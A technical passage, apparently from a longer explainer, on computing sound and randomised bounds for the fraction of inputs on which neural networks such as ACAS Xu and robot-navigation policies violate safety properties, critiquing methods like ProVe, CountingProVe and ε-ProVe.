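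The shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful descriptions of how it works gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. When a proof replaces part of a network with a simpler description, it has to allow for the largest error the omitted details could cause. In a real network these small errors may largely cancel, but the proof has to add up their worst cases, so the bound gets looser with each simplification.

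Understanding a network can shorten a proof about it, as in the small example network. Propagating all 64 boxes of the 8-by-8 grid gives only an upper bound of 14.1%, while the two linear inequalities derived earlier, y ≤ x1 + x2 and y ≤ 2·x2, give the exact value.

Larger networks rarely allow such a complete explanation. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, applied the approach to networks trained to combine permutations. Their proof took about a third as long as testing every input, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained. These networks were small, and the method is still far from practical for large ones.

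### When a lower bound is the right one

Proving a model unfit requires a lower bound. On the 8-by-8 grid, the lower bound of 4.7% proves that the example network breaks a limit of 4%. The upper bound of 14.1% does not prove this, because a network with no failures can have the same upper bound.

A lower bound stays valid even if it is far too low. For one ACAS Xu network, Marzari and colleagues turn a lower bound of 2.35% into "at least" 23,547 failing points on a grid with steps of 0.001. That number is 2.35% of a 1,001 by 1,001 grid, which covers two inputs, but ACAS Xu networks have five. The actual number of failing grid points is probably much larger. If so, "at least 23,547" is still true, but an upper bound calculated with the same mistake would be false.

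The other main use is retraining. A developer who wants to add failures to the training data can draw any number of examples from a box in which every input provably fails. An over-approximation also contains some safe inputs, and training the network to change its answer on those could do harm. The developer can still draw examples from an over-approximation by first running the network on each one and keeping only those that fail.

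Some training methods need neither bound. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) penalised a robot during training in proportion to the share of inputs around a dangerous situation on which it failed. They estimated this share by testing random inputs, because formal verification would have been too slow to repeat throughout training. An error in the penalty may slow learning, but nobody relies on the penalty as evidence that the finished robot is safe.

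### Counting the undecided boxes

Whether a box-splitting program produces an upper or a lower bound depends on what it does with the boxes it couldn't settle. On the 8-by-8 grid, interval propagation labels 55 boxes safe and three failing, and leaves six undecided. The same run can produce any of these figures:

| Treatment of the six undecided boxes | Calculation | Reported rate | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
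| Leave them out of the failing total | 3/64 | 4.7% | Lower bound |
| Count them as failing | 9/64 | 14.1% | Upper bound |
| Leave them out of the region as well | 3/58 | 5.2% | None |
| Count half of each | 6/64 | 9.4% | None |

The last figure equals the true value only because this example is symmetric. For the capped version of the network, the same rule would give a positive rate even though no input makes it fail.

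If a paper describes adding up the boxes that violate the property, the result is a lower bound, or the exact value if no volume is left undecided. Some papers report a "safe rate" alongside the violation rate and call the two complementary, but they add up to 100% only if the program has decided every box. In the example, the safe rate is 85.9%, the violation rate is 4.7%, and the remaining 9.4% is undecided.

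A reader who has the program can also run it again at a finer precision. Smaller boxes never decrease a lower bound or increase an upper bound, so a reported rate that rises is a lower bound and one that falls is an upper bound.

### What published violation rates count

It is hard to tell from the papers on ProVe which bound they report. In 2021 Corsi and colleagues defined the violation rate as the share of the region for which the computed output range contains no acceptable output. Every input in that share fails, so by this definition the violation rate is a lower bound on the failing fraction.

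The same paper also calls the violation rate an upper bound, but on the probability of failure in actual use, which is a different quantity from the share of volume. It also says that a rate of zero means the property is verified. That doesn't follow from the definition, because a program that hasn't decided any boxes would also report zero. A rate of zero does verify the property if the run ends with no undecided boxes.

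ProVe's printed algorithm is designed to compute an exact value. It returns undecided boxes to the queue and stops when the queue is empty, at which point the upper and lower bounds coincide. However, the main text doesn't specify how ProVe counts a box that is still undecided at the precision limit ε.

The printed formula leaves a thin gap between the two halves of each cut. If the program works exactly as printed, some undecided volume falls into these gaps and is never counted as safe or failing, so the violation rate is a lower bound. The gaps don't shrink in proportion to the boxes. With ε = 0.01 and an interval from 0 to 1, the piece that ends at 1 has a width of 0.49 after the first cut, then 0.235, 0.108, 0.044 and 0.012, and the sixth cut leaves nothing of it. The released code may handle this differently.

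Later descriptions don't resolve the question. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi and colleagues call ProVe over-approximating and describe its result as the size of the subdomains "which include violating inputs". Counting every box that includes at least one failing input would give an upper bound. But a few pages later they say that ProVe adds up the sub-intervals that violate the requirement, which again suggests a lower bound.

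The 2020 version of the metric has a different problem, because it estimates output ranges by sampling. In one comparison by Corsi and colleagues, 20 samples gave a range 0.0063 wide, while ten million gave a range 0.0091 wide. When ranges are too narrow, the program classifies boxes as safe or failing too readily. Few boxes remain undecided, so the result looks precise, but the violation rate can be too high or too low.

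With an incomplete verifier, the exact counter of Marzari and colleagues over-counts only if it treats "unknown" boxes as failing, and it would under-count if it left them out. Marchesini and colleagues cite the 2021 paper for the metric but define it in yet another way, as the true ratio of the violating part of the region to the whole region. A reader who compares "violation rates" from two of these papers may therefore be comparing a lower bound with an exact value.

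### SAT and UNSAT

The labels SAT and UNSAT cause similar confusion because their meanings are reversed in some papers. In the 2021 paper on ProVe, SAT means that the network respects the property, and the definition of the violation rate labels the failing part of the region UNSAT. In the 2023 paper by Marzari and colleagues and the 2024 shielding paper, SAT means a violation.

Even works by the same author can use different conventions. ProbVerNet, a software package by the lead author of the 2023 paper, includes a verifier that prints SAT for a robust network and UNSAT for one that isn't. In one of the package's several property formats, Y stands for the outputs the network is allowed to produce, and in another it stands for the action the network must never choose.

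Confusing the two conventions replaces the failing fraction with the safe fraction. If someone gives the acceptable condition y ≤ 1.5 to a counter that expects the violating condition, the exact answer for the example network becomes 90.625% instead of 9.375%, and the bounds from the 8-by-8 grid become 85.9% and 95.3%. A reader might be suspicious of numbers this high, but not of a swap between 45% and 55%. The simplest check is to run the network on a few inputs from a box labelled failing.

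### Comparing two models

A model with a smaller upper bound can still fail more often. On the 8-by-8 grid, interval propagation gives an upper bound of 14.1% for both the example network and its capped version, although the example network fails on 9.375% of the square and the capped version never fails. If someone analysed the example network on the finer 16-by-16 grid and the capped version on the 8-by-8 grid, the example network would have the smaller upper bound.

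Ranking networks requires intervals that don't overlap. The five ACAS Xu intervals discussed earlier overlap, but those that Marzari and colleagues give for three two-input networks do not. These are 19.7% to 22.6%, 54.13% to 57.5% and 66.21% to 69.1%, so the order of the three networks is clear at the stated confidence.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated surgical robot arm to lift fatty tissue away from a kidney tumour. One version received a penalty during training whenever it left a safe workspace or touched an organ, and another didn't. The researchers then computed violation rates for 11 properties, each of which limits the arm's movement in one direction. The average rate was 3.07% with the penalty and 27.02% without it.

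Pore and colleagues describe adding up the parts of the region that violate a property, but they call the result an upper bound on the probability of a violation. They give one figure per property instead of a pair of bounds. If the figures leave out undecided boxes, the true average for the penalised version could be higher than 3.07%, but the ranking still holds if undecided boxes make up less than 23.95% of the region on average for that version. If the figures include undecided boxes, the same margin applies to the version without the penalty. The undecided share is probably small, because the program keeps cutting until it can settle each box. The ranking is therefore probably correct, though the published numbers aren't enough to prove that.

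The uncertainty matters more for the individual properties. For the penalised version, nine of the 11 rates are 0.0%. These zeros would nearly prove nine safety properties if they were upper bounds, with less than 0.05% of each input space left unproven because of rounding, but they would prove nothing if they were lower bounds.

All of the penalised version's recorded violations come from the other two properties. One of these, which concerns the side where the spinal column lies, has a violation rate of 24.4%. A version trained on only three of the properties had a rate of 0.0% on that property, but 100% on another and a worse average of 14.52%. Pore and colleagues point out that some violations would do more damage than others, so the version with the lowest average isn't necessarily the safest.

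## Randomised bounds and sampling when guaranteed bounds are too slow

With more than about a dozen inputs, splitting the region into boxes can take so long that the sound upper bound stays close to 100%. Random sampling gives a useful answer on many of the same problems in seconds, but its bound holds only with a stated confidence.

### Uniform sampling

A plain sampled estimate is the share of N uniformly drawn inputs that fail. Its typical error is the standard error,

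standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N)

where p is the failing fraction. For the example network and 10,000 draws, this is √(0.09375 × 0.90625 / 10,000) = 0.0029. About 95% of such estimates fall within 0.6 percentage points of the true 9.375%.

The number of inputs doesn't appear in the formula, so 10,000 draws are as accurate for an image classifier with 784 pixels as for a network with two inputs. Making the error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many draws. With box splitting, the computation needed for the same improvement grows steeply with the number of inputs. Box splitting is still better with two inputs, where interval propagation narrowed the gap between the bounds to 0.07 percentage points with 3,069 propagations. A 95% interval of that width takes about 2.4 million draws.

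Sampling also works for any network, because it only requires running the network. If the network is run on the deployed system, the estimate includes the effects of that system's rounding errors, which a proof that assumes exact real arithmetic leaves out.

An exact binomial interval turns the count into a randomised bound. The 95% upper bound is the largest failure probability p at which a sample would contain no more failures than observed at least 5% of the time. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% at each end. With 938 failures in 10,000 draws, the two-sided interval is 8.8% to 10.0%, and the one-sided upper bound is 9.9%. The common shortcut of taking the observed failure rate plus or minus two standard errors gives nearly the same interval here but is unreliable for small counts. For two failures in 20 draws, it gives about −3% to 23%, whereas the exact interval is 1.2% to 31.7%.

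The stated confidence assumes that the number of samples, N, doesn't depend on the results. A developer who keeps sampling until the upper bound falls below a limit will report wrong bounds more than 5% of the time.

### When no draw fails

If a fraction p of the region fails, all N draws pass with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound for a sample without failures:

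upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

If n independent random draws all pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n when n is large. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded, and for 99.9% confidence it becomes 6.9. At 95% confidence, the upper bound is 13.9% after twenty passing draws, 0.3% after a thousand, and 0.0003% after a million.

No finite sample can bring the upper bound on the failing fraction to zero. If one input in a billion fails, there is a 99.9% chance that a million random draws will all pass. Showing that the fraction is exactly zero requires a proof that covers the whole region.

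Small failing fractions also take many samples to estimate accurately. If a fraction p of the region fails, an estimate with a standard error of 10% of p needs about 100/p samples. That is 10,000 samples if p is 1% and 100 million if p is one in a million.

### Sampling rare failures in stages

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem with multilevel splitting, which Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described in 1951 for particles passing through a shield. The method replaces one very unlikely event with a series of fairly likely ones. It needs a score that shows how close an input comes to making the model fail, such as the output y in the example. The adaptive version works as follows.

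1. Draw a set of random inputs and compute their scores.
2. Choose a level that a fixed share of them reach, for example the best-scoring tenth.
3. Discard the inputs below the level and replace them with copies of the others.
4. Move each copy by several small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the region or takes the score below the level. This spreads the copies over the part of the region above the level.
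5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the new inputs until the level reaches the failure limit, then multiply the shares together.

Suppose the example network's output must stay at or below 1.999 instead of 1.5. The failing fraction is then 3.75 × 10^−7. With a share of one tenth, the six levels lie at about 1.484, 1.837, 1.948, 1.984, 1.995 and 1.998. The output exceeds 1.999 on 37.5% of the area where it exceeds the last level. Multiplying the shares gives the failing fraction, 0.1^6 × 0.375 = 3.75 × 10^−7.

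Plain sampling would need about 270 million draws for a standard error of 10% of this value. Splitting would need about 5,600 inputs per level, or 39,000 in all, if the inputs at each level were independent. The real reduction is smaller but still large, because the inputs start as copies and so aren't fully independent, and each random step takes another run of the network.

The result depends on how well the score guides the copies towards the failures. Suppose a network fails in a broad area surrounded by high scores and in a narrow spot surrounded by low scores. The copies will gather around the broad area, so the estimate will usually miss the narrow spot, and the method gives no warning when it does.

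If the network never fails, the levels approach the limit without reaching it, so Webb and colleagues stop and report zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen threshold. They point out that a completed run could only have produced an estimate below that threshold. The true fraction could still be higher, so the threshold is not an upper bound. When the method does find a failing input, anyone can confirm it by running the network on it.

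In 2018, Webb and colleagues could also argue that formal verification didn't scale to common image classifiers. The leading verifiers now handle many such networks, though mostly for yes/no questions. Later work on rare events includes *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020), which also covers random forests (collections of decision trees), and *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (2024), on estimates meant to err on the safe side.

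### CountingProVe

Marzari and colleagues' CountingProVe was inspired by a 2007 method for counting the solutions of logical formulas. It randomly reduces the region to a box small enough for an exact counter, then scales up the result. One round has five steps.

1. Draw random inputs from the current box and keep those that fail.
2. Find their median along one input variable and cut the box there, so that each side contains about half of the failures.
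3. Choose one side at random and discard the other.
4. Repeat with the next variable until the box is small enough to count exactly in a fraction of a second. In the experiments, the program made 17 or 45 cuts before its first attempt.
5. Divide the failing volume in the final box by the volume of the original region. Multiply by 2^s, where s is the number of cuts, and then by 2^−β, where β is a small positive number that sets the safety margin.

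In the example, half of the failing area has x1 below 0.8125. Cutting there leaves a failing area of 3/64 on either side, and doubling it gives the correct 3/32, or 9.375%. Cutting at x1 = 0.75 instead leaves 1/32 on the left and 1/16 on the right, so doubling gives 6.25% or 12.5%, which still average 9.375%. An uneven cut makes single rounds less accurate but doesn't bias the average.

The same is true for any number of cuts. Each failing input has a 2^−s chance of ending up in the final box, which the factor 2^s offsets. After step 5, the result of a round is on average 2^−β times the true failing fraction. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds c times its average with probability at most 1/c. With c = 2^β, this means that a round overstates the failing fraction with probability at most 2^−β.

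With β = 0.02, as in the main experiments, this probability can be as high as 98.6%, so a single round gives almost no assurance. CountingProVe therefore runs t independent rounds and reports the smallest result, which is too high only if every round was too high. The probability of that is at most 2^(−βt), which is 2^−7, or about 0.8%, for t = 350. For an upper bound, CountingProVe does the same with the safe inputs and subtracts the result from 100%, again with an error probability of at most 0.8%.

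Marzari and colleagues state that the two bounds hold together with the same confidence as each one alone, at least 99%. Their proof doesn't support this, because the interval is wrong if either bound is wrong. Adding the two error probabilities (the union bound) gives a total error probability of at most 1.6%, so the proven confidence for the interval is about 98.4%. Running 383 rounds for each bound instead of 350 would raise that confidence to 99% and take less than 10% longer.

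The table compares some of the published intervals with more precise values. For the first three ACAS Xu networks, the more precise values come from samples of a million inputs in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*.

| Network | CountingProVe interval | Time | More precise value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs | 19.7% to 22.6% | 42 min | 20.78% (exact count) |
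| Two inputs | 54.13% to 57.5% | 34 min | 55.22% (exact count) |
| ACAS Xu 2.7 | 2.35% to 5.22% | 240 min | 2.65% (sampled) |
| ACAS Xu 2.9 | 0.18% to 2.77% | 239 min | 0.30% (sampled) |
| ACAS Xu 4.9 | 0.10% to 2.61% | 247 min | 0.15% (sampled) |
| ACAS Xu 3.3 | 0% to 2.54% | 245 min | 0% (proven) |

All six intervals contain the more precise value, and the exact counter had timed out on all four ACAS Xu networks. But the upper bounds are loose when failures are rare. For a property that holds on every ACAS Xu network, the upper bounds for the five networks shown in the paper ranged from 2.26% to 2.88%.

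The safety factor explains much of this. Even when every input is safe, a round's result for the safe share averages 2^−0.02, or 98.62%. The smallest of 350 results can't be higher than that on average, so the average upper bound on the failing fraction is at least 1.38%. CountingProVe at its published settings therefore can't be expected to show that a failing fraction is below 1%. Setting β = 0.001 lowers the 1.38% to 0.07%, but the same confidence then takes 7,000 rounds.

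A larger β saves time but widens the interval. On the second network in the table, β = 0.1 with 70 rounds took eight minutes and gave 51.36% to 59.17%, while β = 1.5 with five rounds took 32 seconds and gave 19.39% to 84.35%. Drawing more inputs to place the cuts narrows the interval. With five million inputs instead of 1.5 million, the original settings gave 54.17% to 56.42% but took an hour.

Plain sampling gives better intervals on all these problems. For ACAS Xu 2.7, about a thousand random inputs would give a 99% binomial interval as narrow as the one CountingProVe computed in four hours. The million-input sample took about half a second and gave an interval of roughly 2.61% to 2.69%. On these networks, CountingProVe itself draws three million inputs to place a cut, and the first such sample would give a tighter interval than its final result.

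The original method for logical formulas is useful because solutions can be so rare that uniform sampling never finds one. When the failing fraction is a few per cent, uniform sampling finds failures easily. CountingProVe also works poorly when failures are very rare. If its samples contain no failures, it cuts at random, and a single round that ends in a box without failures reduces the lower bound to zero.

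### ε-ProVe and boxes that are probably safe

ε-ProVe, the method in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, uses samples to show where the failures are, which a sampled percentage doesn't. It divides the region into boxes labelled safe, failing or undecided. This works like the box splitting described earlier, but ε-ProVe estimates each box's output range from random inputs instead of using interval propagation.

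The sampled range is usually narrower than the true one, so the guarantee has to be weaker. It comes from a result on tolerance limits that Samuel Wilks published in 1942. With n random inputs, the probability that at least a fraction R of the box has outputs no lower than the smallest sampled output is

confidence = 1 − R^n

This holds for any continuous output distribution. For R = 0.995 and a confidence of 99.9%, n must be at least 1,379. If all 1,379 draws are safe, one can be 99.9% confident that at most 0.5% of the box fails. The zero-failure formula gives the same bound.

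A box with this guarantee can still contain failures. Suppose the example network's output must stay at or below 1.95, which it exceeds on 0.094% of the square. If ε-ProVe draws 1,379 points from the whole square, there is a 27% chance that none fails and it labels the entire square safe. It would then be true that at least 99.5% of the square is safe, even though the property does not hold everywhere in it.

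Each box adds a chance of error, so a run with more boxes needs more draws per box. With 10,000 boxes, an overall confidence of 99.9% requires about 3,216 draws per box, and the experiments used 3,500. However, the theorem's calculation includes only the boxes that end up with a label, and the program can mislabel any box it tests. The calculation should use the number of tested boxes, and 3,500 draws per box are enough for about 41,000 of them at the same confidence.

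The table gives experimental results. The last column is an exact count for the two-input network and an estimate from a million random draws for the others.

| Network | Inputs | Boxes labelled safe | Share they cover | Time | Safe share of the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 0.4 s | 79.1% |
| ACAS Xu 2.1 | 5 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 26.9 s | 99.25% |
| ACAS Xu 2.7 | 5 | 2,165 | 95.69% | 23.6 s | 97.35% |
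| ACAS Xu 3.3 | 5 | 1 | 100% | 0.4 s | 100% |
| Robot navigation | 22 | 545 | 64.72% | 60.6 s | 67.59% |

(The small network also appears in the CountingProVe table. Its failing share there, 20.78%, would leave 79.22% safe instead of 79.1%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

Across all the networks, the boxes covered on average 1.27% less than the reference safe share. This gap can be large relative to the failing fraction. For ACAS Xu 2.1, the area outside the safe boxes is 2.53% of the region, more than three times the sampled failing fraction of 0.75%. A randomised upper bound must also include possible failures inside the safe boxes, which raises it to 1 − 0.995 × 0.9747, or about 3.0%.

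The number of boxes depends heavily on where the program cuts. On ACAS Xu 2.1, the best rule chose the input and position that best separated the sampled safe points from the failing ones. It produced 2,462 boxes in 27 seconds, compared with 22,853 boxes in 4 minutes 20 seconds when the program chose an input at random and cut at the median of the safe points.

The researchers checked the guarantee by running ProVe on all 252 safe boxes of another two-input network. ProVe found failures in two boxes, covering 0.031% of one and 0.0488% of the other. Both are far below the permitted 0.5%, which the paper misprints as 0.05%. The researchers also used the formal verifier VeriNet to confirm the property for ACAS Xu 3.3 and for a navigation network that ε-ProVe had labelled entirely safe.

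The paper also gives a guarantee that the safe boxes cover a certain share of the truly safe area. This guarantee requires the smallest box to take up more than a fraction 1 − R of the region, and 1 − R is 0.5% in the experiments. But the program could make up to 18 successive cuts, and 18 halvings leave a box with only 0.0004% of the region. The coverage guarantee therefore doesn't apply to these runs, but the safety guarantee doesn't depend on it.

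### From most of a box to all of it

RF-ProVe, the 2025 method that proposes regions with decision trees, also guarantees only that most of each region has the required property. PT-LiRPA, a newer method in Marzari's thesis, is meant to give a statement about every input in a box. It estimates each neuron's range by sampling, widens that range by a margin, and uses it in place of a guaranteed range when computing linear bounds.

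The margin is necessary because Wilks's result limits how many inputs fall outside the sampled range but not how far outside they fall. PT-LiRPA calculates the margin with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. At the lower end, for example, the margin is proportional to the gap between the two smallest sampled values.

Finding extremes by sampling is much harder than estimating a fraction, because the number of draws needed grows rapidly with the number of inputs. Suppose the region is a unit cube and the worst input lies well inside it. With two inputs, 145 draws give a 99% chance that at least one falls within 0.1 of the worst input. With ten inputs, the same chance requires about 18 billion draws. Marzari therefore derives the margin from the pattern of the sampled values instead of relying on a draw close to the worst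 input.

On a small two-input network whose true output range is −33 to 18.9, ordinary linear bounds gave −42 to 24.3 and PT-LiRPA gave −34.91 to 24.3. On seven image classifiers, with a stated confidence of at least 99%, PT-LiRPA certified input changes 1.6 to 3.6 times as large as those certified by CROWN, an early verifier based on linear bounds. These experiments measured robustness, not the fraction of inputs that fail, but the same labels could be used to add up the volumes of safe boxes.

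The guarantee requires stronger assumptions than that of ε-ProVe. The margin formula is exact only in the limit of very large samples, and it assumes a regular pattern in the extreme values that ReLU networks may not show until the program has split on their neurons. In the small example, the sampled output range without linear bounds ended at 18.83 even with the margin added, slightly below the true maximum of 18.9.

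The thesis also states the same confidence for a whole run regardless of how many boxes the program processes. Each box has its own sampled ranges and chance of error, so the proven confidence should fall as the number of boxes grows. Setting a stricter confidence for each box would correct this but widen the margins. In a test on one digit classifier, the PT-LiRPA bounds were already looser than ordinary linear bounds at confidence levels above about 99.5%.

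### Choosing between a sampled and a sound bound

For plain sampling, the chance of error is a minor drawback because it is easy to reduce. An interval with an error probability of one in a million is only about twice as wide as a 99% interval from the same large sample. But error probabilities add up when someone relies on many bounds at once. The published CountingProVe intervals for 34 ACAS Xu networks each have a proven confidence of 98.4%. If the runs were independent, the proven probability that all 34 are correct is only about 59%.

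The loss is more serious when the individual boxes matter, as they do for a guard, because a box that ε-ProVe has labelled safe can still contain failing inputs, even at a higher confidence level.

Sampling can also be combined with sound bounds. On the 8-by-8 grid for the example network, only the six boxes that interval propagation left undecided need sampling. With 10,000 draws in those boxes, the standard error of the total failing fraction is 0.0005, compared with 0.0029 for the same number of draws over the whole input space. The sound bounds of 4.7% and 14.1% remain valid even if the sample is unrepresentative.

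## Using a verified bound as the reference value for a faster estimate

Researchers check the accuracy of a fast estimate by comparing it with a better one. The exact failing fraction is usually impractical to compute, so they often use the result of a slower verification run as the reference value. *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (2023), by Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli, describes how a program computes such a result by adding up the volumes of all the boxes in which every input violates the property.

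In 2020, Corsi and colleagues used the verifier Neurify as the reference for their sampling method. On three ACAS properties, Neurify took 240 to 363 seconds to compute the share of the region where the property holds. The sampling method came within 1% of Neurify's figures and, they report, was 527% faster on average.

Comparing a faster estimate with a verified figure treats that figure as exact. If the figure is an upper or lower bound, part of the apparent error comes from the gap between the bound and the true value.

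### Ten navigation models

Marchesini and colleagues tested the sampled violation rate behind their training penalty by comparing it with the rate from ProVe on ten models saved at random points during training. The networks have 13 inputs: 11 distance readings from a laser scanner, plus the distance and direction of the goal. Each of the three properties forbids one movement when an obstacle is close on that side. The property for forward movement covers all inputs whose straight-ahead reading is at most 0.05, whatever the values of the other inputs.

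The table gives averages over the ten models.

| Forbidden movement | ProVe | 100 draws | 1,000 draws | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 81.48% | 81.0% | 81.1% | 81.17% |
| Left | 73.9% | 73.5% | 73.63% | 73.65% |
| Right | 74.2% | 73.6% | 73.67% | 73.68% |
| Mean | 76.53% | 76.00% | 76.13% | 76.17% |
| Mean time | 157 s | 0.053 s | 0.056 s | 0.060 s |

Marchesini and colleagues report that sampling had an average error of 0.69% of ProVe's mean with 100 draws and 0.47% with 10,000, which are gaps of 0.53 and 0.36 percentage points. That is accurate enough for a training penalty, and sampling was about 2,600 times as fast as ProVe.

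The gap shrinks very slowly, though. With 100 times as many draws, sampling error should fall to a tenth, but the gap fell by only a third. ProVe's figure is also higher than all three sampled figures on every property. ProVe would produce this pattern if it counted leftover undecided boxes as failing. (The thin gaps that its printed formula leaves between boxes would push its figure the other way.)

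We can't tell from the published numbers whether this is the cause. If the researchers made 10,000 fresh draws for each model and each property, the mean of the 30 estimates has a standard error of at most 0.08 points, and the gap of 0.36 points is much too large to be chance. If they reused the same draws for all ten models, the standard error could be as high as 0.24 points, and chance could explain the gap.

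The paper also reports a spread after each average but doesn't define it. For 100 draws, the spreads on the left and right properties are 0.2 and 0.1 points. If each model were tested on fresh draws, sampling error alone would give the ten models' estimates a standard deviation of about 4.4 points, so the reported spreads can't be the ordinary standard deviation between models.

### Sampling error and bias in the reference value

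The difference between an estimate and a reference value has two parts:

estimate − reference = (estimate − true fraction) + (true fraction − reference)

More draws reduce the first part but leave the second unchanged. Suppose someone tests uniform sampling on the example network and uses the complete verifier's upper bound from the 16-by-16 grid, 10.16%, as the reference value. The true fraction is 9.375%, so the reference value is 0.78 points too high.

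| Draws | Typical distance from the true fraction | Typical distance from the reference value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.92 points | 3.02 points |
| 10,000 | 0.29 points | 0.83 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 points | 0.78 points |

Sampling is nearly exact, but in the last column its error seems to level off at about 0.8 points. A faulty sampler whose estimates were always 0.78 points too high would get a perfect score there.

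The bias matters more when the failing fraction is small. At 76%, a bias of 0.36 points is negligible. But in one task, the finished policies that Marchesini and colleagues had trained with the penalty averaged failing fractions of about 4% and 5% on two of the properties, as measured with ProVe. The same bias would be 7% to 9% of those values. The ten test models have much higher rates, so they provide little evidence about accuracy in that range.

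A property that a verifier has proved gives an unbiased reference value, since its failing fraction is exactly zero. Marzari and colleagues used one such property, φ3, to check CountingProVe. This is a good test of whether a method overstates failures, but it can't show whether the method misses them, because a method that never finds a failure would also score perfectly. Small networks with a known, non-zero failing fraction, such as the example network, test for both faults.

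A large sample can also serve as the reference value. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* uses one to evaluate ε-ProVe's boxes wherever exact counting is infeasible. For the navigation network with 22 inputs, the million-draw sample has a standard error of only 0.05 points, so nearly all of the 2.87-point gap between the sample's estimate and the share covered by ε-ProVe's safe boxes must come from safe inputs that the boxes leave out.

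### Comparing intervals instead of single numbers

A fairer comparison keeps the uncertainty on both sides:

1. Run the verifier and report its lower bound L and upper bound U, with all undecided volume between them.
2. Draw inputs uniformly from the same region, independently of the verifier, and compute a sampling interval at a stated confidence.
3. Check whether the two intervals overlap.

If both programs are correct, [L, U] certainly contains the true fraction, and the sampling interval contains it with the stated confidence. The two intervals can then fail to overlap only if the sampling interval misses the true fraction.

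For the example network, the complete verifier's bounds at n = 16 are [0.0859, 0.1016]. The earlier sample of 10,000 draws gave a 95% interval of about [0.088, 0.100], which lies inside these bounds, so the two results agree.

This agreement is not a very strict check. With the same bounds and number of draws, any estimate between about 8% and 10.8% would pass, so the check would usually miss a one-point bias in the sampler. The best way to make it stricter is to narrow the wider interval. The verified interval is 1.57 points wide and the sampling interval about 1.2, so here that means splitting the boxes further.

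For routine checks on many networks, 95% confidence is too low, because about one sampling interval in 20 would miss the true value even if nothing was wrong. At 99.9%, a mismatch is worth investigating, and the sampling interval is only about 1.7 times as wide.

The published ProVe figures for the navigation models can't be used for this check because they include only one number per property. All nine sampled values are below the published numbers. That is expected if they are upper bounds, but if they are lower bounds, one of the two programs may have a fault.

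### What a mismatch can mean

An estimate is comparable with the reference value only if both cover the same region and property. All failures of the example network have x2 above 0.75, so if the sampler draws only from the upper half of the square, it will find a failing share of 18.75% instead of 9.375%. A small difference in the property can change the rate just as much. Marchesini and colleagues print an inequality that requires the forbidden action to have the lowest score, but their algorithm counts a violation only when that action has the highest score. With several actions, these rules can give very different rates. The close agreement with ProVe suggests that both programs used the second rule.

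Two methods can give different failure rates if they treat ties differently. The inputs that produce ties usually occupy no volume, but a ReLU network can be constant over a whole area. The capped version of the example network outputs exactly 1.5 on 9.375% of the square, so its failing fraction is zero if 1.5 is acceptable and 9.375% if the output must stay below 1.5. Marchesini and colleagues' algorithm counts a tie as a violation, while an example in ProbVerNet counts it as satisfying the property. Ties can't explain why the sampled navigation rates are lower than ProVe's, because counting them as violations can only raise the sampled rates.

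**Non-uniform sampling.** If a program draws each input as the average of two uniform random numbers, it favours the middle of the square. Its estimate for the example network will then settle at 2.9%, however many draws it makes.

A grid with steps of 0.5 is too coarse. It has nine points on the square, and one fails, so an exact count gives 11.1%. Box splitting has a similar problem if it reports only one number. With interval propagation and boxes of width 0.25, the upper bound is 18.75%, which looks wrong next to a sampled 9.4%. The full interval, 0% to 18.75%, is wide but contains the sampled value. Matching ProVe's smallest step to the robot's sensor, as Corsi and colleagues did, doesn't guarantee a narrow interval.

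**A bug.** Either program may contain one, and so may the code that loads the network or rescales its inputs.

Sorting the draws by the label of the box they fall in helps distinguish these causes. On the 16-by-16 grid, about 8,984 of 10,000 uniform draws should fall in safe boxes, 859 in failing boxes and 156 in undecided ones. If the counts are far off, the sampler is covering the wrong region or covering it unevenly. This check doesn't require running the network. If the counts are right but some draws in safe boxes fail, the programs use different networks, properties or rules for ties, or the verifier has mislabelled a box.

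Overlap can't reveal a mistake that both programs share. If someone enters the wrong limit in the property file and both programs read that file, their answers will agree and both will be wrong.

### Agents that never collided

In the study of grid agents mentioned at the start, test results and verified rates seem to contradict each other. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi and colleagues trained these agents in a simulated grid called Jumping World. The network receives the agent's position with random noise of up to half a cell, readings from four obstacle sensors, and the target's coordinates. The property is that the agent must not move towards an obstacle it detects next to it.

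The 25 agents, five from each of five training runs, each completed 500 episodes of 200 to 300 steps without a collision. They reached the target in 91% to 95% of episodes and got stuck in endless loops in the rest.

The paper's table gives ProVe's violation rates for these agents as 0.05 to 0.09, without a unit. These values are percentages, so they correspond to roughly one input in 2,000 to one in 1,100. The paper defines the rate as a percentage of the input domain, and the same measure reaches 6.5 in another table, which is too high for a fraction.

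If every action had been a uniform draw from the verified region, an agent with a rate of 0.05% would have collided about 60 times in its roughly 120,000 actions, and the chance of seeing no collisions would have been about one in 10^26. The episodes must therefore have sampled a different set of inputs, so both results can be correct. The property applies only when there is an obstacle next to the agent, so many actions fall outside the region. Within the region, the agent meets only the situations its own route leads to, while the verified rate weights every combination of position, sensor readings and target equally.

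The failures are real, since runs that started near them had collision rates of 1.1% to 2.1%. Those rates don't confirm ProVe's figures, because the researchers chose the starting points for being close to failures.

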